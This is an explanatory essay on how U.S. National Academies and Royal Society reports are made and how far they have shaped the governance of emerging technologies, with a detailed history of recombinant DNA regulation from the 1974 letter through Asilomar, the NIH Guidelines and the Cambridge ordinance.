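# How useful scientific academy reports have been for governing fast-moving technologies

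## What an academy consensus report is and how one is made

A national academy is a self-governing body of scientists, engineers or physicians that elects its members for their achievements and advises government. In the United States, three academies work together as the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. The United Kingdom's academy of science is the Royal Society. Over the past half century, these bodies have reported on technologies that developed faster than the law: recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from one organism into another), nanotechnology (materials engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre), gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population), geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) and artificial intelligence.

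In the United States, such advice mainly takes the form of consensus reports. These are reviewed reports in which an appointed expert committee states the conclusions all its members accept, usually with recommendations. How useful a report is to a government depends a good deal on how it is made, especially on who can shape the result and when.

### Academies and their governments

Abraham Lincoln signed the charter of the National Academy of Sciences on 3 March 1863. The U.S. Code's *National Academy of Sciences* chapter requires the academy to "investigate, examine, experiment, and report on any subject of science or art" whenever the government asks. The government pays the academy's actual expenses, but the academy may not take compensation. An engineering academy was founded under the same charter in 1964 and a medical academy in 1970. All three are private and have no regulatory powers.

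Agencies seek advice from an academy even though they employ their own scientists. An executive order, last amended in 1993, allows an agency to hire the academy without competition when it judges that nobody else can supply the necessary "expertise, independence, objectivity, and audience acceptance". Audience acceptance is probably the most revealing item, because an agency may already know roughly what the science supports and still need a verdict that its critics will accept. The academies can also recruit people whom no agency could afford to employ, since about 6,000 experts a year serve on their projects as volunteers. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) quotes Neil Shubin, president of the National Academy of Sciences, giving the institution's own view that the academies have "played a leading role" whenever a breakthrough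 technology emerged.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act regulates the outside committees that advise federal agencies, but its definition of an advisory committee, in the U.S. Code (2024), excludes any committee that the National Academy of Sciences creates. Since 1997, Congress has attached conditions to this exemption. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, an agency that commissions a study may not use the resulting advice if any agency or federal officer managed or controlled the committee.

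The Royal Society, founded in 1660, has a different relationship with its government. Its charters give it the general purpose of promoting excellent science and its use for the benefit of humanity, and it treats policy advice as one activity among several. The Fellows elect a governing Council from among themselves. The Society's *Trustees' report and financial statements* (2025) attributes its authority to the eminence of its Fellows and its independence from government. According to the same accounts, the Society had an income of £157.6 million in the year to March 2025, including £124.0 million from grants. It gave scientists £112.6 million in research grants and spent £9.3 million on the priority it calls "Influencing UK and international".

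Much of the Royal Society's grant income is public money. For the previous year, the Charity Commission's *The Royal Society of London for Improving Natural Knowledge* entry lists £112.7 million from five government grants. The American academies finance their studies one at a time, chiefly with money from the federal agencies that request them. Both arrangements can raise doubts about independence. Readers may doubt an individual American report because the agency that requested it also paid for it. The concern about the Royal Society is more general, because it advises a government that provides most of the research money the Society distributes.

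### From request to release

The academies have described their procedure in much the same way for two decades. The fullest account is EPA's *NRC Report Development Procedures*, a set of booklets for committee members and reviewers, one of them revised in 2005. (The NRC, or National Research Council, was the academies' operating arm.) The National Academies' *Our Study Process*, a web page archived in 2016, matches it closely.

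A study begins with a sponsor, which is the agency, legislature or foundation that requests and pays for the report. Sometimes Congress requests a report and an agency pays for it. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) originated in the 2021 defence authorisation act, and the National Science Foundation funded it. In January 2026, Congress directed NASA to contract for the expedited study behind the National Academies' *Assessment of the Technical and Scientific Capabilities at NASA Goddard* (2026), so NASA pays for a review of one of its own centres. The academies' volunteer boards can also propose a subject and then look for a funder.

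The sponsor and academy staff next negotiate the budget, the schedule and the statement of task, which sets out the questions the study committee must answer. The sponsor has the most influence at this stage. Committee members have no say because the academies have not yet appointed them. A senior committee of the academies' governing board must approve the result, and it often changes the wording and occasionally declines the study.

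Small differences in wording can change what a study covers. The academies describe the Goddard mandate as covering recent "facilities, budget, and personnel actions" at the centre. The statement of task covers technical capabilities and the facilities needed to house them, but not budget or personnel actions.

The National Academies currently refuse projects for which the evidence base is insufficient, and they avoid those that would require value judgments or resemble advocacy. These rules are sensible for established fields but awkward for new technologies, because evidence is thinnest in the years when a government has the most freedom to act, and whether to proceed at all is partly a question of value.

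Once the academies and the sponsor have agreed on the task and budget, the sponsor officially has no control over how the study is conducted. However, any substantive change to the project needs the agreement of every sponsor, so a committee cannot change its question on its own, even if the subject shifts during the work and the original question becomes outdated.

Staff then collect names for the committee, which usually has 10 to 20 members. Sponsors may suggest people but cannot select them. The president of the National Academy of Sciences makes the appointments, after several layers of internal approval. The public can comment on the proposed names, normally before the appointments become final.

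Members may hold strong opinions, provided they remain open to evidence and others on the committee balance their views. But the National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2025) disqualifies people if the committee's work could directly and predictably affect their own finances, those of a spouse, partner or dependent child, or those of an organisation that currently employs them or pays them for advice. Assets worth less than $15,000 do not count, but consulting income counts at any amount. The academies may waive this rule when they cannot find anyone else who has the expertise, is available and has no conflict, but they must then publish the conflict as "unavoidable". They did so on the Goddard committee for Wanda Sigur, a former aerospace executive who holds shares in Lockheed Martin, a NASA contractor.

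The exception for unavoidable conflicts of interest will probably matter more in AI than in most fields, because so many of the people who understand the technology work for companies with a stake in the advice. The ten-member committee on AI and work included employees of Microsoft, J.P. Morgan and the payroll company ADP, and its report disclosed an unavoidable conflict.

Critics have found the academies' conflict-of-interest rules inadequate in practice. Taylor, in *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*, reported that the academies tightened their rules in 2017 after committee members were found not to have disclosed ties to industry. In a letter to the academy's president, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wrote that undisclosed potential conflicts had left the institution's credibility "on shaky ground", and it made 11 recommendations (POGO, 2021).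 The 2025 policy requires members to disclose relevant relationships and public statements from the previous five years, both when the committee forms and in the report itself. Disclosure is a weaker safeguard than exclusion, however, because a member who left an affected company last year may still serve.

The committee gathers evidence in public and deliberates in private. If anyone other than members and academy staff attends a meeting, it counts as a data-gathering meeting and is open to the public, with narrow exceptions such as for classified or proprietary material. Companies, campaigners and the sponsor's officials can make their case at these meetings but may not attend the deliberations. The academies keep their written submissions in a file open to inspection. For a closed meeting, the academies publish only a brief summary of who attended and what topics came up.

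Members usually draft the chapters with help from staff, who may write and edit but may not add their own conclusions. The committee as a whole is the author. Most committees end in unanimity, and members are clearly under pressure to agree, though the academies warn them not to reach agreement by weakening the analysis. In the booklets that EPA reproduces, the academies advise that explaining a disagreement may be worth more than "unanimous conclusions that are so limited" that they add nothing. A member who cannot accept the majority's view may append a dissent of up to 5,000 words. Dissents are rare, but the possibility of one gives each member some bargaining power over the text, which no outsider has.

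The draft then goes to independent reviewers, whose names the committee does not learn until publication. They judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions, regardless of whether they agree with them, and whether the report answers its statement of task without exceeding it. The committee must reply to every comment but need not accept it, and monitors decide whether the replies are adequate. The academies' Office of Peer Review gives final approval, so the institution can hold back a report that the committee considers finished.

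Under the instructions to reviewers, a report should generally not recommend reorganising an agency or raising its budget unless the statement of task specifically calls for such recommendations. A committee that thinks a technology needs a new regulator may therefore have trouble proposing one if it wasn't asked to.

A list of reviewers gives a report less authority than readers might think. The nine reviewers of the AI and work study included Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The academies did not ask the reviewers to endorse the conclusions, and none of the nine saw the final draft before its release.

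Sponsors receive the report only after sign-off and cannot suggest changes. The academies may brief them and Congress up to 24 hours before publication. By law the final report must be public, apart from exempt material such as classified information. The academies may make minor factual corrections soon after release, but they do not otherwise revise a published report, even if the science has changed. They may commission a new study, but it needs its own sponsor, statement of task and committee.

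### Shorter and looser products

Academy publications look alike but differ considerably, and journalists and officials do not always distinguish them. According to the definition printed at the front of National Academies reports, a consensus study report represents the institution's position on the statement of task.

Unlike consensus reports, proceedings record what people said at a workshop or similar event, and each opinion in them belongs to the participant who voiced it. Citing a workshop for what "the National Academies found" is therefore a mistake.

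A rapid expert consultation is a short paper by a few subject experts on a narrow topic that existing evidence can address. The academies review it before release, but the views are its authors' own, and it contains no policy recommendations. The academies used this format in 2026 for the effects of AI on cybersecurity.

The letter report, an older form, is a brief report written as a letter to the sponsor. The academies' review guidelines group it with "other abbreviated documents", which go through outside review under separate criteria.

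### How advice acquires force, and three ways to measure it

Consensus reports are not binding. The American academy's charter requires it to answer the government but does not require the government to act on the answer. Recommendations take effect only when someone with authority adopts them, mainly in one of four ways. A legislature can write a recommendation into statute. An agency with the legal power can turn it into a regulation. A research funder can make compliance a condition of its grants, which is often quicker than legislation or regulation but reaches only people who take the money. When a committee calls for a research programme, a government can put the recommended sum in a budget.

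Three measures make it possible to compare reports on very different technologies. One is foresight, or how well a report's statements about hazards, capabilities and pace match what happened later. Foresight is easiest to judge when the committee made specific claims. A warning that a technology "may pose risks" shows little foresight because it is almost certain to turn out right.

Uptake is the adoption of a report's recommendations in a law, regulation, funding condition or budget. Praise from ministers and citations in speeches do not count. The difficulty is showing that the report led to the policy. In the Royal Society's 2025 trustees' report, its executive director, Julie Maxton, writes that the government has adopted the Society's main recommendations on land use and energy storage and accepted its argument for longer-term science funding. That may well be so, but a government can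 arrive at the same policy for its own reasons. The case for a report's influence is stronger where officials cited it or copied its wording.

Request-to-report time is the number of months from the formal request for a report to its publication. It includes the negotiation and contracting before a committee first meets. The academies usually estimate that a study takes six months to two years, but that estimate may not include this earlier period. Even the expedited Goddard study took most of a year, from Congress's call for it in January 2026 to the public briefing scheduled for 4 December.

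Report-to-rule time is the number of months from a report's publication to the first binding rule that reflects it. A funding condition counts as a binding rule for the people it binds, but a budget line does not, so a report whose only uptake is a budget line has no report-to-rule time. A short interval doesn't necessarily show that the report prompted the rule, since regulators may have been drafting it before the committee reported.

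## Four views of what these reports achieve

The people who write, commission and study academy reports disagree about what the reports accomplish. Academy leaders believe reports guide governments well because they are independent and reviewed. Some scholars of technology and law think reports arrive too late to matter for fast-moving technologies. Others object that expert committees define the problem too narrowly and present value judgments as technical findings. Researchers who have studied officials at work mostly believe reports take effect slowly and indirectly, by changing how officials think.

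All four views have lasted for decades, partly because nobody has the data to settle the argument. In 1978 a National Research Council committee found no systematic evidence that efforts to connect research with policy had the results their sponsors hoped for. *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), by another of the council's committees, reached the same conclusion, although advising government had become a large industry in the meantime. Both committees wrote about social science, but the 2012 committee thought its analysis also applied to other sciences.

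### Reports guide decisions because they are independent

In Kearney's September 2026 article, Neil Shubin, the academy president, credits the academies with helping officials weigh the possible benefits and harms of new discoveries. The academies describe their work as "independent, objective advice" and their reports as the evidence-based consensus of expert committees.

There are good reasons for this view. A government facing a new technology hears mostly from people who expect to profit from it and people who fear it. A committee that neither group controls can give an account that both have some reason to believe. Outside reviewers catch errors and unsupported claims before publication. And when members who began with different opinions sign the same text, officials learn what those members can agree on, which they could not learn from individual testimony.

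This rests on an older theory of expertise, usually known as "speaking truth to power". Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, rejects the theory but summarises it fairly in *Technologies of Humility* (2003). In this theory, experts are supposed to establish the facts without political influence, and the facts then limit what politicians can do.

The National Research Council quotes another argument, that institutions used to improve mainly by trial and error and that research can now replace some of this expensive learning. The argument was about social policy, but it seems even stronger for a technology such as a gene drive, which might be impossible to recall after release.

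Journalists have described the reports' effects similarly but more modestly. Benowitz writes in *Suit Puts Focus On Advisory Panel Consensus-Building* that academy reports often help resolve scientific disputes, assess the state of research fields and influence policy and funding decisions.

The academies make a stronger public case for their procedures than for their results. Kearney's article lists recent publications on AI in research, employment, biotechnology and cybersecurity, but it names no law or official decision that changed because of them. The 2012 committee acknowledged this gap and assumed that using science makes policies more likely to have the consequences policymakers intend.

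If Shubin's claim is right, the hazards that committees took most seriously should generally be the ones that mattered later, and governments should have adopted the main recommendations. Academy reports should also have done better than advice from bodies without the same independence and review, because otherwise something else explains their success. Confident statements that soon proved wrong would count against the claim. So would a series of careful, well-reviewed reports that governments ignored, or evidence that ministers take an industry association's advice just as readily.

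### Reports come too late for fast technologies

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what he called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, a society can still change how it develops but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

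A technology's effects are hard to foresee early on. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that young technologies are still changing form. Their effects become visible only when people build them into products, use them widely and depend on them. By then, companies have invested, customers have adjusted and other systems rely on the technology, a condition Collingridge called entrenchment.

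American administrative law may make the trap worse. As Wansley explains in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, agencies need a great deal of information before they can justify a rule, so they wait. While they wait, the new industry consolidates and gains political strength. Wansley's examples are fracking, e-cigarettes and self-driving cars.

An academy committee faces much the same problem as the agency. If it reports early, the evidence may support only general warnings, but if it waits for firm findings, whole industries may already depend on the technology by the time it reports.

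Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues that technologies are speeding up while the law is slowing down. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he defines the pacing problem as what happens when a technology affects society too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations. As evidence, in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with Allenby and Herkert, he contrasts exponential growth in computing power and similar gains in reading and synthesising DNA with the slower reactions of legislatures, agencies and courts.

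In one of Marchant's examples, Congress tied its requirements for meeting the ozone standard to the standard then in force, with no allowance for a new one. Congress could have foreseen the conflict, because the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant writes that when law falls behind technology, some problems are governed by obsolete rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

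Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. Faster committees and legislatures would ease the pacing problem without solving Collingridge's dilemma, because even a committee that reported within a week would be guessing about effects that had not yet occurred.

Collingridge therefore wanted governments to make decisions they could correct. Genus and Stirling explain that his advice included keeping several technical options open, preferring options with low fixed costs when the cost of fixing a mistake is unknown, and continuing to look for errors. A committee following this advice would spend less effort predicting harm and more telling the government how to make decisions it can later change.

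Marchant recommends soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that the law does not directly enforce. His best example is stem cell research, where the leading journals require authors to show they followed agreed standards. An academy's recommendations can also take effect through journals or research funders, long before a legislature acts. But soft law is often weak. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez examined 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised.

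Not everyone thinks delay is a fault. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws passed in the first alarm over a technology entrench established companies, suppress experiments and replace long-standing legal principles with "bespoke but brittle rules". If so, a slow study might do some good by postponing a bad statute. Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), doubt the dilemma itself. They question its assumptions about timing, knowledge and power in light of how research and innovation have changed, and add that Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma and proposed ways to keep technology controllable.

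Dates provide the best test of whether reports come too late. If they do, some reports would already be out of date when published, and the first binding rules would follow years later or never. Early reports would be vague, and specific ones would come after the important commercial decisions. Even one report that appeared before a technology was widely used, identified the right hazards and led to a binding rule would show that a government can sometimes escape the dilemma. Who caused the delay also matters. If a committee reported promptly and a legislature then did nothing for ten years, Marchant would be right about the law, but the committee would not be to blame.

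### Committees define the problem too narrowly

Jasanoff and J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, question who decides what a committee should try to foresee. Their objection would remain even if the committee worked quickly and had excellent foresight.

They make this argument with Krishanu Saha in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay on gene editing in Issues in Science and Technology. Experts, they argue, reduce a broad public question to "the risks that scientists know best", which are usually physical and biological. The public then has to defer to scientists, who do know more about those risks. People who ask who will own the technology, who will benefit from it or whether anyone should use it at all seem to have misunderstood the science. Their concerns persist and later cause political conflict.

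Their main example is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where molecular biologists drew up safety guidelines for recombinant DNA research. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) sees the meeting's legacy as the approach to scientific self-regulation it established, rather than its specific rules.

Jasanoff's earlier work on regulation illustrates the claim that committees present value choices as technical ones. Regulators setting limits for toxic air pollutants have used the idea of a "maximally-exposed person", and an advisory committee may have to say who that is. It could be someone who spends a lifetime beside the factory fence or a more typical neighbour. Measurements can show how much each of them inhales, but not which of them the law ought to protect. If the committee presents its choice as technical, then in Jasanoff's words, "claims of objectivity hide the exercise of judgment".

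Scientists can also do a great deal of good work without correcting a poor assumption. Jasanoff notes that toxicologists kept refining their tests while assuming that people encounter one chemical at a time, although in ordinary life they encounter many at once. Academy review may not catch this kind of error, because reviewers judge a report against its statement of task and need not ask whether it was the right task.

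Collingridge shared some of this distrust. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought experts tended to be too optimistic and too technical, and that they served the large organisations that commissioned their work. He also worried about fields dominated by a few people. His example was the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Unlike the academies, Collingridge expected experts to disagree and saw nothing wrong with scientists acting as advocates. He would therefore probably have found a unanimous report less reassuring than its sponsor did.

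The critics do not think public meetings are enough. Jasanoff concedes that participation can come too late to change anything and that greater openness sometimes inflames a dispute. She and her co-authors want a process that returns to its original questions as people gain experience with a technology. They found a model in a 1996 report by the National Research Council, so the academies' own committees can apparently be more radical than academy procedure. *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, 2019) later proposed that scientists continually examine their own practices alongside scholars from other fields and representatives of the public. Jasanoff has also called for more attention to dissent and minority views to restore trust in experts.

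The 2015 essay describes how Germany's national Ethics Council made its members' disagreement public in a 2011 report on genetic testing of embryos before implantation. Eleven members wanted to prohibit the testing under all circumstances, while thirteen would allow it under tight restrictions. Parliament followed the majority. Legislators could see that the experts disagreed over principle and were almost evenly split.

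The academies have accepted some of this criticism. The National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017) has a chapter on public engagement and cites Jasanoff and her colleagues among those calling for a broad public dialogue. This is evidence that academy committees can consider more than physical risk. It does not fully answer the critics, because a committee can recommend public engagement without giving the public any say in the questions the committee itself asks.

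This criticism is hard to test fairly, because after any controversy somebody can say that the experts left out the important issue. The safest method is to compare the statement of task that the academy and sponsor originally wrote with what people later disputed. If Jasanoff and Hurlbut are right, most disputes should concern matters that the task excluded or the report mentioned only in passing. Their case would be weaker if the main disputes were about ordinary scientific errors, or if committees, without being asked, regularly raised ownership, fairness and the option of not proceeding. It would also be weaker if reports with broad tasks were no more perceptive, and no more acceptable to the public, than reports with narrow ones.

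### Reports change how officials think

Carol Weiss, an American sociologist, studied what government officials did with research. In a 1977 article that Conaway quotes, she concluded that officials use research less to find solutions than to "orient themselves to problems". Ideas from many studies gradually reach officials and the interested public and affect which problems they notice and which options they consider, often after everyone has forgotten where the ideas came from.

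In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss (1979) distinguished seven ways of understanding the use of research. Three kinds of use are most relevant to academy reports.

Instrumental use means applying a finding directly to a decision. The National Research Council gives the example of the American census, whose results determine, almost by formula, how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives. An academy report would be used this way if a regulator copied its recommended safety limit into a rule.

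Conceptual use occurs when research changes how people understand a problem, whether or not it settles a particular decision. The Coleman report of 1966, a federal study of 600,000 pupils and 60,000 teachers, is an example. Earlier research had mostly focused on what went into schools, such as spending per pupil. The Coleman report measured what pupils achieved and found that family background explained the results as much as the schools did. Outcomes soon became central to debates about social programmes.

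Symbolic use means using research for appearances or advantage. For example, a ministry that has already decided not to regulate a technology might commission an 18-month study and tell every critic to wait for the report. The study may be excellent, but its main function is to put off the critics. Scholars' terms vary somewhat. Weiss wrote of tactical use, such as citing research in support of a bill, while others added a separate symbolic category for gathering information that nobody intends to take seriously.

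Weiss thought it took "an extraordinary concatenation of circumstances" for research to influence a decision directly. The 2012 committee largely agreed. Research is only one influence on policy, studies often conflict, and intermediaries condense and reinterpret them before officials see them. Officials have to build coalitions, and they are more likely to use science to defend an opinion they already hold than to form a new one. By one estimate, programmes whose funding depended on evidence of effectiveness received less than 0.2% of non-military discretionary federal spending in 2011.

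Weiss warned that the result of indirect influence might resemble "endarkenment" as much as enlightenment, because many of the ideas that spread this way are partial, oversimplified or wrong. The 2012 committee saw some value even in the self-serving use of science. Once a politician argues from evidence, opponents find it harder to ignore that evidence or leave it unchallenged.

Weiss's account seems the most realistic of the four, but it is the hardest to disprove. Even when a government ignores a report, its authors can say the report changed the debate. Researchers cannot observe what officials are thinking, and officials may not know where they got an idea. The University of Michigan opened a centre to study the use of research in 1970 and closed it in 1985. The 2012 committee took this as an early sign of how difficult the subject was.

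Documents can partly overcome this problem. If a report changed how officials thought, its terms, categories or list of options should appear in later official papers but not in earlier ones. Those papers might include failed bills and regulations that departed from the report's recommendations. If officials already used the same language before the report, or clearly took it from elsewhere, the claim that the report influenced them fails. If they kept defining the policy issue exactly as before, the report probably had no conceptual effect, even if they often praised it.

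### Where the views part

These accounts are partly compatible. A report could be independent and accurate, come too late for the law it was meant to inform, and still affect the next law. The accounts conflict on the reports' foresight, speed and effect on law, and on who sets the questions.

On **foresight**, academy leaders expect a well-chosen committee to identify the main hazards. Collingridge would expect early committees to miss many of them, whatever their subject. Jasanoff and Hurlbut would expect committees to be reasonably accurate about physical dangers and much less so about social conflict. Each of these three views implies a different pattern of error, so old reports can help to distinguish them. Weiss's account is compatible with any level of foresight, because a mistaken idea can spread as easily as a correct one.

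Academy leaders and Weiss disagree most clearly about the **effect on law**. On the leaders' view, recommendations could often be traced into a statute, regulation or funding condition, while on Weiss's view such cases would be rare and influence would appear mainly in how later laws define the problem. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha raise the possibility that expert advice can also prevent legislation. They argue that many American biomedical scientists successfully used self-regulation to avoid early intervention by lawmakers. The absence of a law therefore does not always mean that advice had no effect.

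**Speed** is central for Marchant, who thinks a two-year study may be of little use. The academies can reply that much of that time goes into the balancing and review that make a report credible. Two years is short for Weiss, because ideas may take much longer to spread. Jasanoff and Hurlbut would see little value in a faster answer to the wrong question, and would rather committees returned to a subject repeatedly.

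The last disagreement is over **who sets the questions**. The academies let the sponsor negotiate the statement of task but exclude the sponsor from the committee's deliberations. This can be defended on democratic grounds when the sponsor is a legislature or an agency, because an elected government should be able to decide what it needs to know. Jasanoff and Hurlbut think that the most important choices have already been made by the time the task is set, without most of the people the technology will affect. Collingridge also wanted those people involved, but as Genus and Stirling point out, he never explained how to identify them in advance. If the critics are right about how much the task matters, two equally expert committees with the same evidence but different tasks should often give a government different advice.

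## Whether scientists can set the rules before governments do: recombinant DNA

In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and they did. Two years later the government made safety rules that biologists had largely written a condition of its research grants. Congress tried and failed to pass a law in 1977 and 1978. People who believe that expert advice can get ahead of a technology often start from this episode. Jasanoff and Hurlbut also start from it, but they argue that it led to a habit of self-regulation that keeps legislators and the public at a distance.

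### The technique and the feared hazard

Bacteria often carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that they copy as they multiply. To make recombinant DNA, a biologist uses enzymes to cut open a plasmid and cut a gene out of another organism's DNA. The cut ends bind to each other, so the gene joins the plasmid and closes the ring again. The biologist then puts the ring into a bacterium, whose descendants carry the foreign gene.

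Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, made the first hybrid DNA in 1972 by a slow and difficult method. Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, simplified it the following year. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the affair in Distillations magazine, quotes Berg as recalling that the new method "made it possible for anybody to do anything".

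Scientists worried about using *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, because strains of it also live in the human gut, where they can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. If a technician swallowed a laboratory strain carrying a toxin gene, a gene for antibiotic resistance or part of a tumour virus, that gene might spread to other people's bacteria.

Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, raised safety concerns in 1971, when Paul Berg's group was planning to move DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, into *E. coli*. Berg was indignant at first but dropped the plan. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he could not say with certainty that he and his staff were safe. He also knew that many newcomers to the work were biochemists, who thought of viruses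 as reagents and had never learned a microbiologist's precautions.

### From a conference vote to a federal rule

Scientists, rather than an agency or legislature, asked for the academy's first advice on recombinant DNA. In the summer of 1973, scientists at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting, heard what the new method could do and voted to write to the academy. Their letter, which *Science* printed, suggested a study committee that might recommend "specific actions or guidelines". Philip Handler, the academy's president, turned to Berg, who met a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. They wrote a one-page letter instead of undertaking a long study.

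*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974 with eleven signatures, including those of Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, and the endorsement of the National Research Council's life sciences assembly. The signatories asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first was making plasmids that might give bacteria a toxin or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, especially cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for caution with ordinary animal DNA. The request was therefore narrower than the moratorium on all recombinant DNA research that later writers often describe.

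The signatories also wanted the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

NIH created its committee on 7 October 1974, ten weeks after the letter. The academy sponsored the meeting, which opened on 24 February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in California. About 150 people came, including 52 foreign scientists, 16 journalists and 4 lawyers.

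For most of the four days, the participants argued about which organisms were dangerous and how to stop them escaping. Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to lift the moratorium with or without guidelines. On the last evening, the lawyers told the scientists that they could be personally liable for an accident. Alex Capron, a law professor, added that weighing the experiments' risks against their benefits was a social decision, which the people in the room were not competent to make. The organisers worked through the night and the next morning presented a plan, which nearly everyone accepted. Under the plan, research could resume with precautions in proportion to the estimated danger, but scientists should not yet attempt the most hazardous experiments.

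The NIH committee met immediately afterwards and recommended the Asilomar plan as an interim guide. Its own rules took another sixteen months. David Hogness, who had signed the 1974 letter, chaired the group that wrote the first draft. When the committee circulated a revised version in the summer of 1975, most people who wrote in thought it was too lax. In December the members compared three drafts and voted on them item by item.

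NIH issued the Guidelines on 23 June 1976. They assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary good laboratory practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and a shower before leaving), and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals. The Guidelines prohibited some experiments, including any release of engineered organisms into the environment.

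The letter therefore came about a year after the request, and the rules followed 23 months later. Both intervals are short, but the second understates how quickly the letter took effect. Researchers stopped the experiments in question at once, so for most of those two years they worked under the letter or the interim plan that followed from it.

### Why researchers obeyed a letter

The deferral had no legal force, yet according to the National Library of Medicine every laboratory observed it, largely because few people could do the experiments. Berg and his colleagues wrote that "several groups" were planning them. Scientists who wanted to try the technique had been phoning Berg for the materials, and some described what he considered horror experiments. The inventors of the method had signed the letter, so anyone who ignored it would be defying the people they depended on for advice and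 supplies.

The letter was also easy to follow. It covered two types of experiment, and the signatories had promised a meeting within months to reconsider. Baltimore, one of the signatories, set aside his polio studies using recombinant DNA, but nobody had to close a laboratory.

The Guidelines then made the advice enforceable. NIH funded the great majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. Biologists were already used to NIH committees judging their proposals, so the Guidelines needed neither a new inspectorate nor an Act of Congress.

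All of this depended on academic scientists being the only people who wanted to use the technique, and that soon changed. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976, the year of the Guidelines, and a company that took no federal money could ignore the Guidelines. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of the Boston biotechnology industry, estimates that commercial work soon accounted for at least 95% of the technique's use.

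### Cambridge writes its own rules

The first serious challenge to this arrangement came from a city council. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and some of its own biologists objected. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, read about the dispute in a local newspaper and called hearings, which began the day NIH issued its Guidelines. He asked why anyone would do such experiments in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. He also talked about the sewers, which carried laboratory waste under his constituents' homes.

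In the summer of 1976 the council imposed a three-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA work in the city and appointed a review board of residents. Its members included a nun, an engineer, clerical workers and Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist at Tufts University. They heard more than 100 hours of testimony, visited laboratories and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research.

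The board reported in January 1977 and did not recommend a ban. The ordinance that followed required strict compliance with the NIH Guidelines, prohibited work needing P4 containment and created a city committee to oversee the universities' safety committees. The board also wanted researchers' health monitored. Baltimore complained that the city had forbidden him experiments that NIH allowed. Still, a group of laypeople with no stake in the research had examined the scientists' rules for months and adopted most of them, which is better evidence that the rules were reasonable than anything the scientists could have supplied.

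Congress enacted none of the controls its members proposed, but Cambridge passed an ordinance that was binding on everyone in the city. For companies there, it was the first binding rule that reflected the academy's advice. The statement in the National Library of Medicine's history that none of the controls proposed by federal, state and local legislators became law is therefore wrong.

### Congress tries and fails

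Events in Cambridge led many biologists to support a federal law, because they feared that every university town would write different rules. They wanted a statute that applied the Guidelines nationally and overrode local rules, but they disliked the bills they got. In early 1977 Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for violations. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have moved control from the health department, which included NIH, to a new national commission with power to set safety standards and license laboratories. Six of its eleven members would have been non-biologists.

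Scientific societies organised against Kennedy's bill. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* reported in August 1977 that more than two dozen of them had agreed on common principles: keep authority in the health department, rely on local safety committees and give researchers a substantial share of the seats. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* records that the 1977 Gordon Conference also sent Congress a letter with 137 signatures opposing the bill. The same annual meeting had raised the alarm about recombinant DNA four years earlier.

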